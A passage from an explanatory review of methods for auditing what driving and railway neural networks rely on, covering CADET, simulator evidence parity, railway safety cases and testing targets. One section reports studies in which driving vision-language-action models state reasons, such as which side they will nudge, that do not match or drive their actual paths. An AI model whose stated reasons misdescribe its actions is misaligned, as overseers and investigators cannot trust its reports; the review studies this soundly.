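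The usual test of a planner replays a recording and measures the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's. This test is open-loop because the car never follows the planner's path, so a mistake has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and each decision changes what the cameras show next. Open-loop scores depend mostly on the car's own speed and direction. They hardly change when a tester removes the camera input, so testers can learn little from a low error about which objects a planner uses.

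### An expectation computed from physics

CADET audits a trained planner without retraining it. It relies on the fact that many recent planners keep an internal list of "queries", each of which holds the network's features for one detected object, along with its position, speed, type and detection confidence. CADET deletes query $i$ from the list $Q$, runs the planning part $f$ again, and measures the change in the path:

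$$r_i = \lVert f(Q) - f(Q \text{ without } i) \rVert$$

Dividing by the largest such change in the scene gives the object's influence $\tilde{I}_i$, between 0 and 1.

High influence is right for a car braking ahead and wrong for a mailbox, so the auditor also needs an expectation. CADET computes one from geometry, as the plausibility $\rho_i$ that the object could affect the drive at all:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

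Here $c_i$ is the detection confidence and $\pi_i$ is the overlap between the object's present or predicted position and the strip of road ahead of the car. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises as the time to a collision gets shorter and is zero for anything not on a collision course. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users. The audit score combines influence and plausibility:

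$$PCR_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1 - \rho_i)\,(1 + \lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments such as sun and rain. It needs repeated measurements of the same object, so it has no effect when the audit uses single frames. CADET flags an object as a shortcut if its score exceeds 0.5 and its plausibility is below 0.6.

The following scores use the average values for four kinds of object in the authors' own simulated scenes.

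| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (protected) | No |
| Mailbox beside the road | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | No |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The billboard's average is misleading, because the simulated planner braked for billboards only in sunshine, where their influence was much higher.

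An expectation of this kind is useful because it is fixed before anyone looks at the results, and a computer can apply it to thousands of objects without labels. But it is too narrow to cover all good driving. A careful driver slows down for a child standing still at the kerb, even though the child is neither in the lane nor on a collision course. CADET would give the child a low plausibility and might report the planner's caution as a fault.

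*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for driving models, has a separate category for such cases. An object is "dormant" if it does not affect the car now but could do so within half a second through a single movement of its own. Three categories (active, dormant and irrelevant) would make a better expectation than a single plausibility score, but they are harder to assign. A large language model drafted the classification, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the scenes, mostly because the model had put objects in the wrong category.

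Errors in the planner's detection stage also affect CADET. A pedestrian the network never detected has no query to delete. If the network estimates her speed incorrectly, as the software in Tempe did each time it changed her label, the plausibility is also wrong.

### A test with planted faults

Real recordings come without a list of the planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a mock planner with two known faults: it brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. They compared CADET with three simpler rules on precision, the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, and recall, the share of shortcuts that were flagged.

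| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Influence that varies with the environment | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| CADET's combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Combining influence with low plausibility clearly works better than using either alone, because influence also flags the cars that the planner should brake for, and low plausibility flags every tree. The test suits CADET, though, because nearly all the planted shortcuts stand beside the road, where its geometry gives low plausibility. A planner that overreacted to something in its own lane would be harder to catch.

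The paper also proposes a benchmark that changes the scene in three ways. Adding or deleting an irrelevant object should not affect the planned path. Changing a relevant object, for example by making the car ahead brake, should move the path in the correct direction. Changing the style, such as from day to night, should not affect the path.

The first of these tests can give a repair a perfect score whether or not it did any good. If the repair hides all objects with low plausibility from the planner, and the tester then deletes the same objects to see whether the path moves, nothing is left to delete and the score is always 1.00. To avoid this, the paper's test inserts a new irrelevant object that was not there when the audit ran. On this version, hiding the flagged objects, which were 13% of the total, raised the mock planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Hiding everything with low plausibility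 raised it to 0.99 but removed 67% of all objects. A stability score is therefore only informative alongside the number of objects hidden.

### SparseDrive on real recordings

The only real planner in the study is SparseDrive, a public network with 86 million parameters that takes images from six cameras and outputs six path points. Guo and colleagues audited it on 81 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The frames contained 4,016 detected road users.

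Deleting a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's path by 0.046 on average (as a fraction of the path), and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore relied mostly on relevant road users. But deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one.

The paper describes this as occasional severe reliance on shortcuts, which is a little too strong. Each frame has dozens of irrelevant road users, and the paper compares the largest of their values with an average. Dividing by the largest change in the scene has a similar effect, because some object always gets an influence of 1, even in a frame where nothing moves the path much.

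Hiding the flagged road users, an average of 1.63 per frame, raised the stability score from 0.887 to 0.896. This is an upper limit, because real frames have no list of irrelevant objects and so only the circular version of the test was possible. The average distance from the human's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that open-loop error cannot reveal a change in what the planner relies on. That may well be true, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the hidden road users were slightly useful.

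Only closed-loop driving tests could show which of these readings is correct, and the study ran none, so nobody knows whether the road users that CADET flagged would cause SparseDrive to brake for no reason or miss a hazard. The authors acknowledge this limitation, along with the small sample and the use of only one planner. They also reset the planner's memory before every frame, so the audit cannot detect errors that build up over time. The audit deleted only detected road users, so it would miss the paper's own example of a shortcut, a building that drivers happened to slow down for.

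### Whether a simulator preserves the evidence

Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, but a model may give the same output on a real image and its synthetic copy while relying on different parts of the scene. Passing in the simulator would then be weak evidence of how the model performs on the road. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this difference. Makers of driverless trains are also concerned about the gap between synthetic and real images.

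One study used 96 real camera images, each with synthetic copies of the same view made by ten image generators. It tested three models, none of which is a full planner: one outputs a steering angle, one marks the drivable road area, and one marks lane lines.

For each image, a program makes a counterfactual image that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The size of the change at each pixel gives a map $M$ of the evidence that mattered most. The program averages each map down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compares the real image $x_r$ with the synthetic one $x_s$:

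$$DFF = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M(x_r)_p - M(x_s)_p\big)^2$$

A low value means that the model used similar evidence in both. A second measure averages the maps over labelled parts of the scene, such as road, sky and poles, to show which parts received more or less weight. Poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to receive less weight in the synthetic images.

Agreement between outputs correlated only weakly with DFF, at −0.14 for road area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, these correlations would be strongly negative, because DFF is lower when the evidence is more similar. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the images and outputs appeared very similar but the evidence differed greatly. Chance alone would give 13.5%, so similar images and outputs were essentially no indication that the evidence was similar too.

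However, "high" similarity is relative here. The generators were not very good, and the overlap between the road areas found in real and synthetic images averaged only about 0.45, where 1 is perfect. For lane lines, even the example chosen to illustrate the problem had an agreement score of 0.20. Most of these synthetic images would have failed an ordinary comparison of outputs, so the study does not show how often evidence shifts in a simulator that passes that comparison.

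To check that DFF responds to a real difference in evidence, the team trained two copies of the steering model. One learned to predict the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. The other was trained with the same patch, but its brightness carried no information, so the model had to keep using the road. On 60 new images, both copies agreed equally well with the original model, yet the DFF between the original and the copy that used the patch was 2.1 times as large as the DFF between the original and the other copy. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish two models that use different parts of the image, but weaker evidence about its intended use, in which the model stays the same and the image changes.

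Repeating the measurement with a simpler gradient-based heatmap revealed a more serious difficulty. The two methods ranked the road-area comparisons similarly (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly agreed on steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Two engineers, each using a different method, would send largely different scenes for review.

Safaei and colleagues recommend that a mismatch in evidence can justify blocking a simulation result or testing the scene in the real world, but that a match should remove only one of several concerns. This rule is sensible, and it is practical because the whole comparison took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. Repairing mismatches is further off, since the generators they trained to preserve the model's evidence did no better than the one trained without that goal.

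### Written reasons

Some recent planners, called vision-language-action models, combine a language model with a driving planner and produce a sentence such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck" before they output a path. As an explanation, this sentence needs the same test of faithfulness as a heatmap. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, some of them compute the text and the path separately from the same image features, so the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

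In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in which the text does feed into the path. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's own sentence, and measured how far the path moved on average. One edit deleted the text and another reversed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They also blanked the camera images to give a scale for comparison.

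Separately, they took every unedited sentence that named a side and checked whether the path ended on that side. The table gives their results for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
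| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's sentences describe its path well but have little effect on it. Removing the text changes the path more than reversing its meaning does. The sentences probably match the path because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both. In Alpamayo-1.5, the meaning of the sentence does affect the path, but the side it states matches the path's actual side less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

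The test of sides may be too harsh on the two Alpamayo models. A car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. The comparison with blanked cameras is also demanding, because a small swerve should never change the path as much as blanking the cameras does. Even so, an investigator could not rely on either Alpamayo model's sentence to learn which way the car was about to go.

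The team also erased from the camera images the object that each sentence named, then ran the models again. The new sentences consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, so the text responds to the scene, but the new path did not always follow the new sentence.

Chembu and colleagues compared 13 models by asking them questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and measuring the error of their paths. The correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, so the models that answered well did not plan noticeably more accurate paths. A sample of 13 models can rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. In a separate check on a single scene, contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. Manalu and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested 349 events, and they found that the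 path did change.

Developers could also compare the sentence with the path while the car is driving, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) investigates. This check could detect when a model outputs "left" and the car goes right, but it would miss the problem in a model like AutoVLA, whose sentence matches the path without influencing it much.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Each of these audits examines one trained version of a model, but two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different cues. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

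Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured it on nuScenes scenes. Their models do not read camera images. They read a list of relations between objects, such as "close" or "far", and predict the car's action, from which the method works out which object caused it. The team trained 100 models built from decision trees and 116 graph neural networks, changing only the random seed within each type. They kept those that scored within 5% of the best, which left all 100 tree models and 32 networks. For each scene they ranked about 40 input features by importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's $W$:

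$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the features' rank totals and their average. $W$ is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if two models rank three features 1, 2, 3 and a third model ranks them 2, 1, 3, the totals are 4, 5 and 9. Their average is 6, so $S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14$ and $W = 0.78$.

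The tree models averaged 0.32, and the neural networks 0.07. Counting only correct predictions raised these to 0.40 and 0.14. The full rankings exaggerate the disagreement, because many features hardly matter and their order is close to random. The tree models agreed fairly well on the most important features, but the networks agreed much less even on those. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the explanation method, which can divide credit arbitrarily between two features that carry the same information.

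When the explanations of two versions of a model differ, both may be faithful. If the same is true of camera-based planners, which nobody has yet shown, a developer could train several equally accurate versions and keep the one that relies on the soundest cues.

### Testing risky scenes without explanations

A tester can also look for errors where they would do the most harm, without explaining the model's outputs. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. Engineers, helped by a language model, first list risky groups of scenes. Each group gets a weight that rises with how severe a missed hazard would be, how common the condition is, how hard it is to detect, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles got 0.23, night scenes 0.19, small or distant pedestrians 0.15 and crowds 0.08. A frame's score is the sum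 of the weights of the groups it belongs to, so a crowd of distant, partly hidden pedestrians scores 0.46. The tester then examines the frames with the highest scores.

Hüger tried this with a small pedestrian detector and 1,000 street images. Each method could choose 200 of them. Of the images chosen at random, 34.0% belonged to a risky group and contained a pedestrian the detector had missed, compared with 98.5% of those chosen by RISC.

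Most of that gain follows from the definition. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risky group, so a random sample's expected score was at most about 37%, even if the detector failed on all 366. The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image with people would have exposed a failure. A stronger detector would allow a fairer test of whether the weights find the right scenes.

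RISC's reporting rule is more useful because it requires the tester to identify groups with too few images to support a conclusion. Only 0.2% of the images showed night scenes and 0.3% showed glare, so we can conclude almost nothing about either, and an average score would have hidden this.

RISC needs no access to a model's internals and, unlike CADET, measures actual errors. But it can only test conditions that someone has listed and can recognise automatically. Hüger had to drop a group for pedestrians at crosswalks because the available signals could not identify them reliably. RISC could therefore miss a detector's dependence on zebra crossings. An auditor of a planner could use RISC to choose the scenes and CADET to check which road users the path depends on in each.

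## The safety case for a driverless regional train

A train can only brake for an obstacle, not steer around it, so it needs little of the path planning that a self-driving car does. Most of the difficulty lies in perception. The system has to detect a person or a fallen tree far enough ahead for the train to stop. From January 2022 to March 2025, a German research project called safe.trAIn investigated how to show that a neural network can do this safely enough to replace the driver of a regional train. Its partners included Siemens, Fraunhofer research institutes, universities and the TÜV inspection companies.

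Railways grade automation from GoA 0, where a driver controls everything by sight, to GoA 4, where the train has no driving staff on board. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, a control centre can still intervene at GoA 4, but nobody in the cab is watching the track.

Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that driverless metros are a poor precedent for regional trains because they run in a protected environment. On an open line, anyone can walk onto the track. Thomas and Conrad list three typical safety goals for the perception system. It must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train needs to pass through, and people who are in that space or close enough for the suction of the passing train to endanger them. It must also avoid unjustified emergency braking, which rules out a detector that reports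 an obstacle everywhere.

### From concerns to evidence

The project built its safety case around a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of AI that could make a system less safe. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Railway engineers already know how to argue that conventional software is safe, so they can make the case for an AI-based system by also showing that each AI-specific concern is under control.

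A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to check. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make such concerns specific, using the example of a network in the train's software that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. A team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts selects the concerns that apply to the network and breaks each into goals. For each goal, the team writes a "verifiable requirement", which must be either met or not met. It then chooses a measurement or working practice that can show whether the requirement is met, and assigns that measurement or practice to a stage of development or operation.

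The concern about synthetic data is a good example. Accidents are rare, so developers have to train and test partly on artificial images, and a network that works on these may fail on real ones. One goal is that the track detector performs about equally well on both. If $PI(D)$ is its performance on a set of images $D$, measured by the overlap between the predicted and true track areas, the requirement is

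$$|PI(D_{real}) - PI(D_{synth})| \le \varepsilon$$

If the overlap were 0.91 on real images and 0.87 on synthetic ones, the detector would pass with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.05 but fail with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.03.

The network could perform equally well on real and synthetic images but process them differently, so Schnitzer and colleagues add a second goal. They propose recording the activations of neurons in chosen layers and requiring that the distributions for real and synthetic images differ by no more than another threshold. This addresses the same problem as the simulator study by Safaei and colleagues, although activations do not show what affected the output.

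To be robust, the detector has to reach a minimum performance under each difficult condition in the operational design domain, such as rain, poor light or dust on the lens. The list of conditions may be incomplete, so the team also has to search for conditions that unexpectedly make the detector fail.

The method makes it easy to see which concerns still lack evidence. Its weak point is the thresholds, all of which Schnitzer and colleagues leave open, recommending that experts set them for each application. They also acknowledge that it may be unclear how a measurement on one component affects the safety of the whole train. A detector can therefore meet every requirement without anyone knowing how often the train would hit someone.

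### What the project published about explanations

Explanation appears twice in the safety case. Concern 15 is "lack of explainability", and according to Thomas and Conrad, one of the five pillars of the project's argument is a sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour. The other four are suitable development processes, redundancy in the system's design, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation.

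Zeller and Schnitzer classify concern 15 as one that existing methods can resolve. They say that developers can carry out "explainability evaluations" while training and checking the network, citing a general survey of explanation methods. This is optimistic, given how weakly Grad-CAM's maps agreed with the effect of masking image patches. Running an explanation method does not show that the explanation is faithful or that the network's decisions have a sound basis.

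The project's own scheme would allow a stricter test. For the invented railway detector that relied on platform edges, the goal could be that detections of people do not depend on the platform edge. The requirement could be that, after an editor paints out the edge in 500 images, the detector still finds at least 98% of the people it found before. As a control, the editor would paint out an equally large patch of gravel. The detector would clearly fail, because it finds no one once the edge is gone. An assessor could check this requirement, though it would not cover a cue that nobody had thought to name. The three concerns that Schnitzer and colleagues work through in detail do not include explainability.

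Hochschule Düsseldorf, a university of applied sciences, developed explanation methods for the project. In its final report, *safe.trAIn*, Geerkens and Sieberichs describe combining layer-wise relevance propagation with QI², their own measure of dataset complexity. QI² produces histograms that show how nonlinear the relationship between inputs and labels is in different parts of the data. The extended version of QI² applies the same analysis inside a network to study how it processes its input.

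Geerkens and Sieberichs say they tested and assessed the combined method, but they do not report what they found about any network. A leading computer-vision conference rejected their paper on the method, although the reviewers commented favourably on its novelty, and an extended version was under review elsewhere when they wrote the report. The rejection does not show that the method fails. The team was also hampered because labelled recordings from trains arrived late and in limited numbers. It dropped a plan to use QI² to monitor the network during operation because it lacked the resources.

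Among the other partners, Fraunhofer IKS examined whether existing metrics were suitable for judging explainability, and its sister institute IAIS contributed ScrutinAI, a visual analysis tool for finding systematic weaknesses in a network. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes SafAIre, a software platform that evaluates models for safety performance, robustness and explainability. The TÜV companies reviewed the safety case, but Fraunhofer IKS calls the review a conceptual assessment, so it was not an approval to run a train.

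All this is weak evidence about the obstacle detector's reasons. Zeller and Schnitzer, Geerkens and Sieberichs, and Fraunhofer IKS name methods and tools, but none of them reports a cue that the detector relied on, an edited image that confirmed it, or a repair that followed. An assessor could conclude from their accounts that the project team knew how it might examine the detector's reasons, but not that those reasons were sound.

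### The concerns that stayed open

Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the safety case falls short because the project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns.

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| 12. Problems with synthetic data | A convincing way to show that the gap between synthetic and real images does no harm |
| 16. Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the corner cases, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data |
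| 18. Uncertainty | Any work on it within the project |
| 21. Data drift | An application of known monitoring methods to this train |

The project judged a fifth concern, "concept drift", irrelevant, reasoning that the obstacles will not change much during the life of a train. This is reasonable for human bodies but less certain for the cues a network may have learned instead. If the detector recognised track workers by their orange vests, a new colour of vest could make it fail.

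Explanations could help with at least two of the open concerns. A heatmap might show that a network trained on synthetic images responds to the unnaturally sharp outline of a pasted-in figure, or it might help engineers find an unusual combination of conditions worth testing. The project instead treated explainability as a separate item to settle during training, so its published argument does not use explanations where the other evidence is weakest.

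### How much testing would be enough

Testers could try running the detector until they had seen enough successes, without asking why it succeeds. Whether this is practical depends on the target.

The safe.trAIn project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a person appearing on the track. If the true failure probability is $p$ and the demands are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ demands is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that $p$ is at most 1% with 95% confidence, a detector at exactly 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

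$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So 299 demands without a failure are enough. If the testers plan to allow one failure, they need 473.

Safety integrity levels for functions that work continuously use a different unit, dangerous failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), gives the range for each level. For a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of a failure-free test of $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so testers need about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$. The table applies this to the upper limit of each range.

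| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With 100 trains running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 342 years |

Each retrained version of the network would also need a new test.

The frequency of demands links the two kinds of target. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours of running. A detector that misses 1% of such people then fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is the upper limit of SIL 1. The same detector could reach 10⁻⁸ per hour only if such encounters happened at most once in a million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast the 80–99% accuracy of typical AI models with the SIL rates, but this comparison is limited because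 converting one into the other requires the number of demands per hour.

Experts do not yet agree on the right target. An earlier risk analysis cited by Thomas and Conrad arrived at SIL 1 for some automated driving functions and up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. Human drivers are one possible yardstick, but they often see an obstacle too late to stop. According to research that Thomas and Conrad summarise, only about 30% of collisions are avoidable even in good visibility. Thomas and Conrad expect that better data on drivers and on the frequency of obstacles could justify a much less demanding target.

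Collecting 299 demands is harder than it first appears, because they have to be independent and representative of real operation. Three hundred frames of one person crossing the track count as one demand, or little more. An average over the whole operational design domain can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. If only three of the 299 people appeared on a foggy night, detecting all three would still be compatible, at the same confidence level, with missing up to 63% of people on foggy nights.

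Evidence about what a detector responds to is attractive because it may apply to untested scenes. If all 299 people in the test stood on platforms, the invented detector would pass without a failure, but an auditor who painted out the platform edge in a few dozen of the same images would find that the detector relies on it. If a detector instead responds to the outline of a body wherever the body appears, engineers have some reason to expect it to work on a stretch of line that was not in the test.

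However, such evidence does not yield a failure rate. Suppose the auditor finds that the detector needs a platform edge in the image to detect a person, and that 30% of people on the track are away from platforms. The detector then misses at least 30% of people, but that figure comes from counting where people are. The auditor used the explanation only to decide what to count. An audit that finds no fault gives no number at all. The detector may depend on a cue the auditor never considered, or it may detect people by their bodies, as it should, and still miss those in dark clothes at night. Schnitzer and colleagues accept a similar limit for their whole method, which they say cannot estimate the probability that a system will cause harm.

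An assessor could try to combine the two kinds of evidence by requiring fewer tests after a good audit. To do that responsibly, the assessor would have to know how often such audits miss a fault. Thomas and Conrad recommend stating and managing the uncertainty of each argument in a safety case, but they give no figures for explanation-based arguments.

### Tracing requirements into the network

Thomas and Conrad see another use for explanations. Safety standards for conventional software, including the railway standard EN 50716, expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. If the doors must stay closed above a certain speed, for example, an assessor can read the lines of code that keep them closed, but a neural network has no lines that fulfil a particular requirement.

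The usual check on whether tests are complete fails too. For ordinary software, testers measure how much of the code their tests execute, because code that no test reaches may contain a function nobody intended. In a neural network, processing a single random image executes nearly all of the code, so this measure is high from the first test and can't be used to judge whether the tests are complete.

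Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, an idea they take from earlier research on verifying neural networks. One micro-ODD might be a worker in an orange vest beside a single track, in rain, at dusk. Engineers would write a requirement for each micro-ODD, check that the training data represents it properly and test the network on it. They would then use explanation methods to identify which parts of the network help meet the requirement. Thomas and Conrad say that tracing each micro-ODD to specific elements of the network in this way would at least partially solve the traceability problem.

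They report no experiment, but one could use L-CRP, the method that splits a detection among a network's channels. An engineer would collect images for one micro-ODD, such as workers in rain at dusk, rank the channels by their relevance to the correct detections, and switch off the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking is right, the network should stop detecting workers in those conditions but still detect, say, cars on a level crossing in sunshine.

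The L-CRP results also suggest that the trace would be broad, because the relevance of a detection was spread over a large share of a layer's channels. A trace is useful in ordinary software because it is narrow, so an engineer who changes ten lines knows which requirements to retest. If every micro-ODD traces to a third of the network, and many share the same channels, almost any change would mean retesting everything.

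A trace can also make a shortcut look legitimate. In the invented railway detector, an engineer who traced the requirement "detect people on platforms" would correctly record that the channel for platform edges helps fulfil it. Someone still has to decide whether the detector should rely on that channel, so the proposal also needs a written expectation of which cues are acceptable.

Dividing the ODD is worthwhile even without the trace, because it makes engineers notice conditions for which they have few images. But the number of parts grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four light conditions, six types of obstacle, five track layouts and four distances make 2,400 micro-ODDs. Demonstrating the 1% target separately in each would take 717,600 demands without a failure.

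Thomas and Conrad do not expect these measures to be enough on their own. They think a single network might reach a basic level of integrity, or perhaps a low SIL, and that most safety-critical uses will also need redundancy, such as two different detectors or a conventional program that checks the network's output. Two detectors that each miss 1% of people would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. If both had learned to rely on platform edges, they would miss the same people, and the second detector would add very little. Using explanations to compare the cues two detectors rely on could be more achievable than using them to trace every requirement.

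### Evaluation without explanations

KI-LOK, another German project, ran from April 2021 to September 2024 with the signalling company Hitachi Rail among its partners. It treated the network as a black box. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) concluded in *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* that nobody can define correct obstacle detection mathematically, so formal proof can cover only the software around the network. They would judge the network itself by its test results and robustness.

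The project's evaluation has four parts. Engineers describe the ODD in a formal vocabulary that also records how likely each condition is. They generate test scenes from this description in a 3D simulator, varying the track layout, weather and objects. They test the network alone and within the whole system, including on deliberately manipulated images. Finally, they monitor the network's outputs during operation. If the results are not good enough, they narrow the ODD or improve the network with more data.

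This approach would probably have caught the platform-edge shortcut, since a person on open track is an obvious scene to generate. It would be less likely to catch a cue that is missing from the vocabulary. Unlike a set of explanations, it can produce an estimate of how often something goes wrong, if the test scenes represent real operation.

A YOLOv8 network detected signs in shunting yards, where trains move slowly to rearrange wagons. A separate monitoring program then examined each detected sign with conventional image processing. It looked for the edges of the half-circles on the sign and measured their angle. If the angle did not match the network's output, the program rejected the detection. This check is interpretable by design, although the network is not.

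Leuschel and colleagues report that the program correctly distinguished three types of sign in all their tests when the image quality was good enough. With poorer images, it rejected some correct detections and occasionally accepted a wrong one. In simulated shunting runs without any checks, the train could hardly move because the network kept falsely detecting stop signals. The program filtered out nearly all of these false detections. To cover correct detections that the program wrongly rejected, a further rule stopped the train if it had not recognised a signal at a known signal position.

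The method worked because a half-circle is a simple shape. Leuschel and colleagues doubt it will work well for other signs and objects. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a person, who may be standing, crouching or half hidden behind a signal box.

The European research project SAFEXPLAIN studied a driverless train that has to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of its doors. *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes two planned uses for explanations in this project. They could help convince a certification authority that developers had trained the neural network properly, and they could help diagnose faults during operation in a system with redundant components.

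The second use is more demanding because a diagnostic system on a moving train has only moments to determine whether an unusual explanation means that the detection is wrong, whereas an auditor preparing a safety case can spend a week checking whether a heatmap is faithful. A false alarm may also stop the train. The KI-LOK program avoids part of this difficulty because it checks the sign itself and does not need to interpret an explanation of the network's output.

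### Only models that can be read?

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reject explanations of trained networks as a basis for trust in safety-critical work. They hold that, for now, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. Any method applied after training gives a representation of the model's reasoning that may be wrong.

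Their example is SHAP, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. An earlier study had used it on a model that takes nine inputs, including trip length, and predicts whether a passenger will take an express or a local train. If some of the inputs are strongly correlated, SHAP can misrepresent which ones the model used.

The disagreement Safaei and colleagues found between heatmap methods supports this distrust. The objection also applies to the micro-ODD proposal, because if the explanation method assigns relevance to the wrong channels, the trace from requirement to network is wrong.

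But the readable models that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues offer as an alternative do not yet exist for this task. Their examples are regression, decision trees and a 1991 expert system for interlocking, which prevents signals and points from being set in dangerous combinations. All of these use a limited number of meaningful inputs. A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels in three colours has more than six million inputs. An engineer could read every weight of a linear regression on them and still not understand the model, and it would not recognise people reliably. A neural network could supply meaningful inputs such as "person shape", but the system would then depend on a network that engineers cannot read.

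The closest approaches cover only part of the task. The explanations for Feifel's pedestrian detector cover its body-part labels but not the boxes it draws, and KI-LOK's readable check works for only a few signs. Taken strictly, the Alstom position therefore rules out neural networks for obstacle detection. This matches current practice, since Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions. However, the position would not help a project like safe.trAIn to run a train without a driver.

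A readable model can also base its outputs on bad reasons. Anyone can read the weights of the hypothetical railway detector, so its fault is easy to find, but the model is no safer until someone finds the fault and repairs it.

The position also understates what an auditor can learn from a network that nobody can read. When an auditor paints out a platform edge and the detection disappears, the auditor has observed the model's behaviour. This observation does not depend on trusting a heatmap, even if a heatmap suggested where to paint. If the auditor also makes a control edit, a safety case can use the result for the scenes tested. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right that a heatmap without such a test should carry almost no weight in a safety case.

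## COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited neural networks that predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient has COVID-19. A peer-reviewed version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021). The researchers published several cues that the networks had wrongly relied on, and confirmed them by editing X-rays. Neither German railway project published such a cue for its obstacle detector.

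Many teams built neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays in the first months of the pandemic and reported high accuracy. They hoped hospitals could use the networks where laboratory tests were scarce, or to recheck patients whose negative test looked doubtful.

### An earlier warning about pneumonia

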